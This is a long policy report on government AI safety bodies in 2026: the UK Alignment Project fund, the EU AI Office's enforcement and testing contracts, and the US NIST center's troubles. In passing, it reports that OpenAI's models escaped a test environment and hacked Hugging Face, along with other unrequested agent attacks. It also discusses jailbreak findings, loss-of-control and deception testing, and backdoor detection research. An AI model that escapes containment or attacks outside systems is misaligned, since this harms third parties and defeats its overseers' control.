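Here V is the volume of each region, with more weight given to places where the ball moves slowly. If aligned and misaligned models both make few errors in training, but the misaligned ones fill nine times the volume, training will produce a misaligned model 90% of the time. Someone who knew that could change the training to shift the volumes and calculate the new odds in advance. The Stanford team will test the method at a larger scale and see whether it can steer training in practice. Even if the formula holds for large models, researchers will still need a way to tell which weights are aligned.

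### Company money in a public fund

The first coalition included the Canadian government's AI safety institute, the research charity Schmidt Sciences, two British research funders, AWS and Anthropic. Before the awards were settled, Irving wrote on social media that his team had found about 100 very promising proposals and needed another £13 million to £17 million to fund them. OpenAI, Microsoft, the Australian government and several private funders then joined, and the total rose by £12 million.

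OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the fund and enough for about 12 average-sized grants. All the new money was enough for about 27, so without it the institute might have had to turn away nearly half of the projects it chose.

Companies that build frontier models have an interest in which safety research gets done. OpenAI said that its money did not influence which projects were selected and only allowed more vetted projects to go ahead, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. The timing supports this for the first round, because OpenAI joined well after the application deadline. Renaissance Philanthropy, a nonprofit, also administers the money, which separates OpenAI from the grantees.

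The fund's written rules are weaker than OpenAI's assurance. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allows each funder to "review and score applications according to their own criteria". The guidance does not stop a company from giving a low score to a proposal that would embarrass it, although that score would be only one of several. By contrast, NSF let its private donors watch the review of its safety grants but gave them no part in the decisions.

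The advisory board raises a similar question. Its members include Zico Kolter, who sits on OpenAI's board, and Sydney Levine, a research scientist at Google DeepMind. Bengio is also a member, and LawZero, which he founded, won a grant. There may be no problem, since the institute checks for conflicts of interest from the first stage and the published rules give the board no role in choosing projects. A list of who recused themselves from which decisions would settle the question.

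A company trying to protect itself would probably have funded a different portfolio. But theoretical work rarely threatens a company's product. A study that tried to show that a particular company's chatbot deceives its users would test the fund's independence much more than a paper on optimizers. Publishing which funder paid for each project, along with all the scores funders gave, would let outsiders see whether proposals for such studies do worse.

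The companies also benefit. OpenAI called the fund a complement to its own alignment work, and said outside teams can explore ideas that "may not align neatly with any one organisation's roadmap". This fits the usual economic case for public research. Irving and the other founders of Resolution argue that most safety research inside AI companies has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely empirical, and that it is easier to speak loudly about bad news from outside. They decided against joining a company partly for those reasons.

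Companies have more influence over the institute through access to their models than through money. The institute could replace a single gift of £5.6 million, which is less than a tenth of its annual spending and funds other people's research. It has no substitute for early access to unreleased models, which the same companies grant voluntarily and could withdraw.

### The second round that did not open

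In February 2026 the British government promised a second round of the Alignment Project for the summer (UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*). In March the project still expected to reopen then, according to its website. By August, the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* said that applications were closed, that the institute was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", and that it expected to offer other academic grants.

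The institute did not give a reason there. By then, the government had abolished the department that ran the funding portal, and Irving and other members of the alignment team had announced that they were leaving to start Resolution. They plan a large office in Berkeley, California, and hope to raise $100 million to $150 million at first, roughly three to four times the size of the Alignment Project. They plan to do their research in-house and may later make grants to other groups, but have not committed to doing so.

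Some of the people who drew up the shortlist are moving to an organization that doesn't need outside applications. A fund that depends this much on a small expert team is fast and well informed while the team stays. NSF's system is slower but copes better with departures because it relies on hundreds of outside reviewers. The shortest grants lasted about six months, so some researchers who came to alignment from other fields have probably already spent their money, and there is no second round to apply to.

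## A regulator that also buys research: the European AI Office

Unlike the UK institute, the European Commission (the European Union's executive) can force a company to make a model safer. Its AI Office enforces the part of the EU AI Act that covers general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots and AI agents. The office also pays outside researchers to develop tests for those models, so its work overlaps with the NIST center's.

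### Powers over developers

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its rules for general-purpose models began to apply on August 2, 2025. Every provider of such a model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also report serious incidents to the AI Office and address risks of large-scale harm. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists these risks as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

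For the first year the Commission had no power to enforce these rules. The office's staff held "technical compliance dialogues" with providers, and the Commission still calls such talks "a first tool of choice". Its enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026. Lawmakers had by then postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027 or later, but they did not postpone the Commission's powers over models.

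| Article | What the Commission can do | Main conditions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 91 | Demand documents and information | The request must give its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, itself or through independent experts | The documents are not enough, or the office is investigating a systemic risk; the office first consults the AI Board, which represents the member states |
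| 93 | Request that a provider comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | A provider that does not comply can face a fine |
| 101 | Fine the provider up to 3% of its yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The provider acted intentionally or negligently |

The AI Office investigates, and the Commission, which it is part of, formally imposes the fines. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* lists misleading answers and refusing access to a model as grounds for a fine, along with breaking a safety rule. Fines are capped at 3% of annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million limit applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million.

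The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on August 10, sets access rules that go further than any voluntary agreement described so far. The Commission can ask for access to a model's weights, source code, and host machines, and for the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. It can ask for everything the company's own employees can use. With that access, evaluators could run activation patching on a closed frontier model, which NSF's shared computing does not let academics do.

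### The research it pays for

In 2025 the Commission invited bids for technical help with AI safety, due by August 25. *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, a forum post urging safety groups to apply, lists the total funding and the value of the first four contracts, or lots.

| Lot | Subject | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | €1.8 million |
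| 2 | Cyberattacks | €2 million |
| 3 | Loss of control | €1.8 million |
| 4 | Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million |
| 5 and 6 | Risks to society; software for testing AI agents | About €2.3 million together |

A consortium led by FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, won the first lot. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) lists SecureBio and SaferAI as partners, along with three subcontractors. For the manipulation lot, FAR.AI will also test models by attacking them. The consultancy Technopolis Group leads the fifth lot until the end of 2028, with partners that include the Dutch research organization TNO.

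In each of the first five lots, contractors start by holding workshops with the AI Office to work out how harm could happen, for instance how someone with a biology degree might use a chatbot to grow a virus. They then set thresholds, such as how much the chatbot would have to raise that person's chance of success before the risk became unacceptable, and build tests that show whether a model crosses them. They also brief the office regularly on new models and incidents and, on request, run uplift studies or attacks on models.

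The €9.08 million in contracts is modest for this list. Over three years it comes to about €3 million a year, roughly a third of the NIST center's annual budget, although the contracts are only part of what the office spends. The largest uplift study calculated earlier, with 766 people in each of two groups, would cost €766,000 at an assumed €500 per participant, which is more than 40% of the first lot's value.

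Regulators and voluntary bodies buy from the same small market. SecureBio (2026) called the European work its second major government contract for biological threat tests, after one from the NIST center. In 2024 the UK institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, paid £400,000 for automated tests of models' knowledge of chemistry and biology. Sharing suppliers saves each government from starting from scratch, but a weakness in SecureBio's methods could affect several governments' tests.

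Most of what the contractors make will stay private, so researchers outside the AI Office won't be able to check or build on it. The European Commission's notice to bidders, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, specifies new evaluation tools that are "private to the Commission". The NIST center also keeps some benchmarks private, but it and the UK institute give away some of their testing software.

The office also draws on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, whom the Commission appointed in June 2026. They serve for two years in a personal capacity, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement*. Yoshua Bengio, whose nonprofit won a grant from the UK's Alignment Project, is a member. Unlike most academic advisory committees, the panel can send the office a formal warning, called a qualified alert, about a model's systemic risks, which can lead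 to an evaluation under Article 92.

Two other parts of the EU system conduct or fund research but cannot punish developers. The Joint Research Centre is the Commission's in-house science service. Since 2023, its European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency has helped officials examine the algorithms of large online platforms. Horizon Europe, the EU's main research program, works more like NSF. The Commission publishes topics, independent experts score the proposals, and the winners are usually teams from several countries. Horizon Europe has funded the European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI, a network of universities and research institutes that began in 2022.

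### One biology question, two routes

If a developer had a new model that might help people with little training grow a dangerous virus, the AI Office would approach the risk quite differently from the NIST center or the UK institute.

| Stage | Voluntary testing body | AI Office |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learning about the model | The developer offers it, often before release | The developer must notify the Commission during development; panel members, employees and business customers can also raise concerns |
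| Opening move | The two sides agree on what to test | The office demands the developer's risk assessment and test results |
| Access | Whatever the developer grants, often a version with fewer safeguards | Whatever the evaluation needs, up to the weights |
| Deadline | In practice, the planned release date | A date that the Commission sets |
| Testers | Its own staff, and in the US experts from security agencies | Its own staff, contractors or independent experts |
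| Result | A confidential report to the developer | Formal findings, which the developer can contest |
| If the developer disagrees | The body can only advise | The Commission can order safeguards, limit or recall the model, and impose a fine |

The voluntary body will usually be faster than the AI Office, as OpenAI's one-day repair of ChatGPT Agent suggests. The AI Office has to send questions, read the answers, consult the member states and issue a decision before it can demand access to a model. Before imposing a fine, it must also send the company its preliminary findings, allow at least 21 days for a reply and let the company see the evidence. In an emergency, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there appears to be an infringement and a risk of serious damage.

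The regulator has the advantage when a developer is unwilling, because it can require the company to switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. This matters a great deal in biology, where the test questions can be dangerous. The NIST center is still researching, with OpenMined, ways to hide test questions from developers, whereas the Commission can solve part of the problem by issuing a decision.

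Secret tests cause trouble later, however, because a company facing a fine will argue that it can't defend itself against questions it has never seen. The implementing regulation lets a limited number of the company's outside lawyers and technical experts read unredacted documents under strict terms, but it also lets the Commission withhold its own confidential material. A court may eventually have to decide how much of a private benchmark the company's experts can see. The NIST center doesn't have this problem because its findings don't lead to a penalty.

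Work at either the NIST center or the AI Office may go unpublished. The NIST center publishes little about American models. The AI Office has not yet announced a model evaluation, and it must protect the business secrets it collects. The public may learn more if the Office fines a company than if the company quietly accepts a warning.

Outside specialists could help with either route, but independence rules make them harder for a regulator to find. Before appointing an independent expert, the Commission must consider the expert's contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. People who know how to test a model for biological risk often learned by working for developers. If the Commission read the rule strictly, it would exclude many of them, but a loose reading would give a developer grounds to challenge the findings.

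### The first four months of enforcement

The office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set concerned safety, security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published full summaries of their training content nor joined the informal dialogues. Much of the office's early work was therefore about copyright, which has little to do with technical safety.

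The unrequested attacks that OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed in the summer became the main test of the office's powers. OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. At a press briefing on September 11, a Commission spokesman said that the AI Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore" and mentioned the possibility of recalling models (Cornelißen (2026), *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The office asked both companies for information after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarized in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

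On November 6 the office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told reporters in Lisbon that both companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes her as saying that officials had learned of some cases from the press, and that companies were sometimes unaware of what their own agents were doing. The scientific panel contributed questions, which, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, covered every case in which a model broke containment, any effects in the EU, and what the companies had since changed.

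It isn't clear whether the Act covers these incidents. Some lawyers argue that it applies only to models already on the market, and these models were still in testing. A Commission official answered that the rules do not apply during tests but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case (Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could also count as a failure of risk assessment. If the companies win the argument that the Act covers only models on the market, the regulator will have the least legal power before release, when voluntary testers have their best access.

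Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" so far and was assessing the replies (Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*). Nobody can yet judge how well the office's stronger powers work.

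Staffing may limit the office as much as the law does. The unit that oversees the most advanced models had 36 staff when enforcement began, while the UK institute, which has no rules to enforce, has more than 100 technical staff (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The unit also had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025 (tportal, *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*). Pour Demain, a think tank, has recommended at least 160 staff for this work by 2030. The Commission is building its own secure test environments, but it will need staff who know how to use them.

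### Should one body do both jobs?

The best argument for combining research and enforcement is that an enforcer knows what evidence it needs. A university team might spend three years developing a measure of deception that no official could use in a case, whereas the AI Office's contractors have to produce thresholds and tests that can support a decision. The office also gains the expertise to tell when a company's safety report is wrong. The reviewers of NIST's cryptography scandal wanted NIST to have the same ability in its dealings with the NSA.

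The power to check also matters because much of the Act relies on what companies say about themselves. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November three policy groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to build the capacity to verify providers' claims about computing and test results. A voluntary body can verify such claims only with the company's help.

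Against this, companies may be less candid with an enforcer. Imagine that a developer discovers that its model helps novices with biology far more than its safety report suggested. Telling the AI Office carries, say, a 10% chance of a €100 million fine for a poor risk assessment, which is an expected cost of €10 million. Hiding the discovery risks a larger fine of €300 million, but only if the office finds out. With a chance q of being caught, hiding is cheaper when

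q × €300 million < €10 million

or when q is below about 3.3%. Telling the NIST center carries no fine, so the developer has less to lose by being open. Real companies also care about their reputations and their staff's opinion of them, which makes concealment less attractive than the sum implies.

The office can respond by raising q. It has opened an anonymous channel for people who work with model providers, and companies that build products on someone else's model can file complaints (Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026)). Its own evaluations would also raise q. It could also promise lower fines to companies that report problems early, as competition authorities do for members of a price-fixing cartel who confess.

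There is little evidence so far on how candid companies are with the office. Mätzler, a lawyer for model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that supervision before August was "very cooperative". Since then the companies have answered the office's first questions and reported incidents, though not fully enough for the Commission. They may be holding back because the office can now enforce the rules, or they may not know everything their agents did. OpenAI and Anthropic made their main disclosures in July, just before the office's enforcement powers began, so their next disclosures will be a better test of their candor.

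Research may also narrow to what a legal case requires. All five risk lots end in tests and thresholds, and none is for interpretability or for finding better ways to train models. A contractor has little reason to pursue strange model behavior that falls outside the contract's risk category. The lot on loss of control is a partial exception because it covers models that deceive people or are hard to align, subjects the NIST center mostly does not study.

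The EU partly avoids this problem by keeping Horizon Europe separate, so a professor with an open-ended question can apply there without promising a result that an investigator can use. But Horizon grants don't include the access to frontier models that the AI Office can compel, and the office can't simply pass that access on, because its legal purpose is to check compliance and investigate risks.

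Embedded evaluation might narrow the gap. Outside evaluators would work inside a company for an extended period, with roughly an employee's access to its models, systems, staff and documents. The AI Office is holding a workshop on the idea in January 2027, and the European Commission's *Call for participants* asks how long evaluators should stay, what they should be free to publish, and when a company could delay or black out parts of their reports. The answers will affect researchers as much as regulators, because evaluators who can publish add to the field's knowledge.

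## The NIST center in 2026: release decisions, independence and proposed laws

US law, unlike European law, does not connect the testing of AI models to decisions about whether companies may sell them. In June 2026 the US government nevertheless forced two of Anthropic's models offline. The NIST center, which tests such models under voluntary agreements, had little influence on that decision. Officials spent much of the year arguing over who should control the center. Some of these events are on the public record, while others are known only from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously.

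### The director who lasted four days

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became the center's director in April. The White House removed him four days later, according to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* in the AI policy newsletter Transformer. His removal is well established, but the reason for it is not. The administration was feuding with Anthropic at the time, and MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a *Washington Post* report that the White House acted after realizing Burns had worked there. In August, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, was still asking the Commerce Department to justify the removal.

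It is reasonable to worry about a director who comes from a company the center tests, and the European Commission has to check its outside experts for similar ties. But Paul Christiano, the center's head of AI safety, kept his job even though he once led alignment work at OpenAI. If the White House was worried about ties to developers in general, it acted inconsistently.

Chris Fall took over about a week after the news of Burns's removal. He had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and had not recently worked at an AI company.

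In May the center's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI caused more trouble. The Commerce Department soon removed the announcement, which CDO Magazine had covered in *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026), from its website without explanation. A *Wall Street Journal* story, reprinted by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, cites unnamed people who said White House officials ordered the removal while they finished an executive order. The agreements seem to have survived, since two people familiar with the center told Transformer that its testing of frontier models continued.

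### The June 2 executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. He had called off the signing of a nearly identical draft in late May after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks lobbied against it, according to Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The order gave agencies 60 days to set up a voluntary process for new models:

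1. The Treasury, the Department of War, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. They also set a threshold for concern.
2. A developer that takes part works with the government to find out whether a model still under development crosses the threshold.
3. The NSA decides whether to designate the model a "covered frontier model".
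4. The developer gives the government access to a covered model, and selected trusted partners can get access too, partly so that they can strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure.

NIST appears in this process only as a body the other agencies must consult. National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk*, a law firm's summary, stresses that the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance of models.

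The center was already testing models for hacking ability, and according to Hindustan Times some officials complained that the order gave its work to a new group. There is a good case for involving the NSA, which knows far more about cyberattacks than any civilian agency. But its role also revives concerns about NIST's reliance on the NSA, on whose advice NIST cryptographers once accepted a flawed random-number generator. This time NIST is the junior partner by design, and the tests are secret. The classified tests cover only cyber capabilities, so the order doesn't change the center's work on biology and chemistry.

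The administration finished the framework in August and, as of September 10, had not published it, according to CBS News.

### Two models offline for 18 days

On June 12 the Commerce Department used its power over exports to order Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone. The department let a group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Also on June 26, OpenAI limited access to its new GPT-5.6 after talks with the administration.

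These dates come from a letter that five Democratic senators sent to six senior officials on August 3, published by the U.S. Senate (2026). According to the senators, the government did not disclose its concern at first, and later accounts described it as a narrow jailbreak finding. The senators accepted that the concern might have been real but called the process "opaque, ad hoc, or unpredictable". They asked who decides, by what standard, and how a company can appeal. They also asked about changes to models that officials might have obtained by threatening export controls, since such threats would make the "voluntary" framework less voluntary.

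The center is part of the department that issued the directive, but it played only a minor part in the decision. Transformer reports that Fall was briefed on the model's abilities and that his staff seem to have tested it days before it went offline. The outcome depended more on a contest among Sacks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and several business leaders.

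The episode gives developers a reason to be less candid with the center, although the center has no enforcement powers. There is no public evidence that its tests led to the directive. But developers now know that a weakness found by one part of the Commerce Department could lead another part to restrict their model, at a cost of 18 days of worldwide sales. In early June, before the directive, OpenAI had called for the center to get more resources and responsibilities.

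The center's research could also make such decisions less arbitrary. The senators asked how officials would tell an isolated jailbreak from a fixable weakness or a dangerous ability. In its study of the Chinese model GLM-5.2, CAISI measured both whether a jailbreak got an answer and how much relevant detail the answer contained. On malicious hacking questions, the best jailbreak tended to reduce the detail. A jailbreak that produces vague answers is a much weaker reason to withdraw a model than one that produces a working attack, and officials need both measurements to tell the two apart.

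### Which publications stopped

The *Journal* story of June 9, citing unnamed people, also reported that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told the center to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out the order. A White House spokeswoman praised Cairncross and said the administration was working closely together, but neither confirmed nor denied the halt. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, responded to the report on June 26 by asking Cairncross to let the center publish "to the extent possible".

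NIST's website shows that the halt was neither complete nor permanent. NIST released the GLM-5.2 assessment on July 17 and a joint study with the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on July 23. The joint study came out a week after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.

| Kind of output | Before June 9, 2026 | From June 9 to early December |
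| --- | --- | --- |
| Assessments of Chinese models | DeepSeek's earlier models, Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, both in July |
| Results on censorship or propaganda in Chinese models | In the first two assessments, but not in the one of V4 Pro | None |
| Assessments devoted to an American model | Two, both in late 2024 | None |
| American models' scores, for comparison | Published by model name | Still published by model name in the GLM-5.2 assessment |
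| Guidance and research on methods | Several reports and drafts | Incident practices in October, a draft on uplift studies in November |

The center kept publishing research on methods, so the Associated Press was only partly right when it wrote in November that the center had "stopped publishing its research". New model assessments seem to have stopped after July, since NIST lists none newer than the Kimi K3 study among its AI news. That gap alone proves little, because five months also passed between the center's tests of Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

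Khanna complained about the missing censorship results, which the center was supposed to produce and, as appropriate, publish under the AI Action Plan. But the V4 Pro assessment had already left them out when it was released on May 1, more than a month before the reported halt. Either officials had begun to narrow the reports earlier, or the center's staff had other priorities.

A former State Department official wrote in Just Security that the center tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release in early 2025, but that the results "languish[ed] internally for months" while Commerce Department leaders failed to decide what to do with them.

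The least visible gap concerns American models, the ones most Americans use. No one outside the government and the companies gets a full account of how these models behave, though the public can still learn something about them from studies of Chinese models. For example, on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in turning a known browser flaw into a working attack, Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57% and GLM-5.2 scored 21%.

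Published assessments reach policymakers. The Kimi K3 study found that the model did not gain full control of a target in any of 41 attack tasks, while the best models did so in about 20. It also found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. Three weeks later Khanna, a member of Congress, quoted the second finding to the Commerce Department and asked what it planned to do. Khanna could not have asked such a precise question if the government had not published the results.

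Officials have a reasonable motive for some secrecy, since a detailed report on what a model can do might help an attacker choose which model to use. The center's reports already limit this risk because they usually give scores and describe the tests but leave out working attacks.

### Reporting to the White House

Fall resigned on July 20 after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that a Commerce Department spokesperson confirmed his departure and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became the center's acting head. The public record does not establish that the White House forced Fall out, although Khanna's letter treats him as the second director it removed. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* noted that the administration had not said why he left.

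NDTV also pointed out that the center was missing from Gold Eagle, a White House program launched in July to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities across agencies. The Commerce Department was on the list of participants.

On October 12, CNA, citing the technology news site The Information, reported that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. A White House official told The Information that the plan resulted from poor coordination with the Commerce Department. But a senior Commerce official told the site that six months earlier, which would have been around the time of Burns's removal, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Kratsios to help manage the center.

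By November 8, some of this seemed to have happened. The Associated Press article *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) cites two former government officials who said the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the request, and no public document describes the arrangement. The center still had no permanent director.

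Critics fear that officials could alter or withhold the center's findings to please the technology industry. Altering results would be worse, but there is no public sign that anyone has done it, and the center published DeepSeek V4 Pro's cost advantage over an American model. There is stronger evidence of withholding, including the reported halt, the removed announcement and the DeepSeek-R1 results that went unpublished for months. Withheld results are also hard to detect because outsiders don't know which tests the center ran. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a national security matter also pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

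Others told the Associated Press that being closer to Trump could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. The June decisions support this argument. The center had tested one of the suspended models and had staff who could explain what a jailbreak did, but senior officials gave its evidence little weight. If Kratsios and Cairncross now hear from the center directly, the next decision may be better informed.

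Both effects could occur together. The more weight the White House gives a finding, the more reason it has to care what the finding is, and the staff will know that their superiors have already removed one director without a public explanation. The Associated Press usefully compares the center to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets safety standards. An agency can influence products and still publish its results, but the rules for publishing need to be in place before a result becomes inconvenient.

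The center's role could change again. On October 4, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate AI policy. Its vice chair, Scott Kupor, said the force was considering outside audits of AI companies and ways for the government to check their safety claims, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. Checking such claims is close to what the center already does.

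### What the center costs

Congress gave the center up to $10 million for fiscal year 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years. The center also received a $10 million loan for fiscal 2025 and 2026 from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for federal technology projects. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, splits the loan evenly between the two years and so puts the center's 2026 funding at about $15 million. The loan period ended with the fiscal year on September 30, and in November the Associated Press still gave the center's annual allocation as $10 million. Without new money, the center's budget falls by a third while lawmakers and the White House ask more of it.

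For fiscal 2027 the administration asked for a large increase, from $11 million to $28 million according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026). IFP puts the same request at $27 million. The difference probably comes from inflation. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists $16.05 million in new program money for AI and a $0.95 million inflation adjustment, which add up to the $17 million increase that Gates and Szakal report. Their starting figure of $11 million is also higher than the $10 million that Congress appropriated for the center, according to most accounts.

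NIST's AI budget would rise from $56 million to $73 million, with the entire increase going to the center and the rest of NIST's AI work staying at $45 million. But funding for NIST's laboratories as a whole would fall by 14%, with cuts to biotechnology and cybersecurity, two fields the center's tests depend on.

By mid-June a House markup had set total laboratory funding at $725 million, close to the request, and the Senate had not yet acted.

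IFP's cost estimates show what different sums would buy. They assume about $350,000 a year for each employee, another 10% for overhead, and then 10% of that total for contracts and grants and 8% for computing. The number of staff a budget B can support is therefore

staff = B / ($350,000 × 1.10 × 1.18) = B / $454,300

| Annual budget | Where the figure comes from | Staff it could support | Contracts and grants |
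| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $10 million | The 2026 appropriation | 22 | $0.8 million |
| $15 million | The appropriation plus half the loan | 33 | $1.3 million |
| $20 million | The bill that the House Science Committee approved | 44 | $1.7 million |
| $28 million | The request for 2027 | 62 | $2.4 million |
| $84 million | IFP's estimate for all the center's tasks | 185 | $7.1 million |
| $100 million | The figure some lawmakers favor | 220 | $8.5 million |

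These figures are rough, but they are close to NIST's own plan, which would add 34 positions for about $16 million, or $472,000 each. Even at $100 million a year, the center would have less to spend on outside research than the $10 million a year NSF planned for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems.

Comparisons with UK AISI vary mainly by whether they count the loan. The Associated Press compares the UK institute's budget of roughly $80 million with the $10 million appropriation, a ratio of eight to one. Transformer uses $15 million and gets "almost six times". Dividing $80 million by $15 million gives 5.3, so Transformer probably also used a slightly higher British figure. IFP compares each body's share of its government's total spending. By that measure, the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain, or 85 times the 2026 appropriation. The dollar ratios are a better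 guide to how many tests each body can run, while IFP's figure better reflects the priority each government gives to the work.

Funding also seems to affect the results. Transformer found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable credit UK AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and the NIST center with finding none. But companies decide what to include in such documents, and a year earlier OpenAI had credited the center with finding two serious flaws in ChatGPT Agent.

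### A law for the center

No statute lists the center's duties, so a commerce secretary could rewrite them, as Lutnick did in 2025, or close the center. The AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) would establish it in law and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorize $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately.

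The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, called the $20 million insufficient and proposed $100 million a year, then withdrew the amendment. He said it was not yet possible to know exactly what the center needed. According to Transformer, the figure was $20 million because a procedural rule barred the committee from authorizing more than a ceiling set by House appropriators. As a result, the bill would authorize $8 million less for 2027 than the administration has requested.

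The administration supports a larger budget. Kratsios told Obernolte at a July hearing that the center "can certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. He said the center needs to recruit talented people for "tours of duty" because they can easily earn more in industry. The bill also caps the number of "critical technical experts" the center may hire. Obernolte proposed an amendment to remove the cap but withdrew that one too.

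The main benefit for the center's research would be stability. A scientist considering leaving a company to work there for two or three years would have more reason to expect the center to last that long. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that, with $20 million, the center could do much the same work as now, somewhat better.

A statute alone would not secure the center's independence, as the dismissal of NSF's entire governing board showed. Congress could protect the research more directly by requiring the center to publish an unclassified version of each assessment within, say, 60 days of finishing it, and to list the tests whose results it withholds. A statutory duty to publish may also matter for outside researchers, because NIST says in its 2027 budget submission that it will follow new grants guidance that bars spending federal money on publishing results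 unless a statute requires the publication or an agency approves it in advance.

### More money, and what it would buy

Calls for a larger budget began before the center existed. In April 2023 Anthropic urged Congress to invest ambitiously in NIST's AI measurement work, arguing that the government needs good ways to measure AI systems before it can regulate them well. On this view, NIST's main job is research, and enforcement is left to others. The proposal also suits Anthropic, which would rather face one well-designed government test than many poor ones, though it suits Anthropic's competitors and the public too.

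In April 2026, 26 organizations asked House appropriators for more funding, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). They praised NIST's work on interpretability as well as testing. The signers included Carnegie Mellon University, which NIST has funded, and FAR.AI, which sells model testing to governments. Both have an interest in the funding, which is a reason to look at independent estimates of need as well.

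IFP estimates that a basic center would cost $26 million a year and a fully equipped one $84 million. The basic center could test new models for the most serious risks but could not work with DARPA, although the Action Plan expects the two to collaborate. The fully equipped center could lend DARPA a small team. In IFP's plan, the workstream that includes this collaboration costs $3.5 million, compared with $24.6 million for developing evaluations and standards. More money would therefore mostly pay for more testing. IFP adds that detecting backdoors and withstanding attacks are still open research problems, and that the center could usefully employ many more people on them than IFP proposes.

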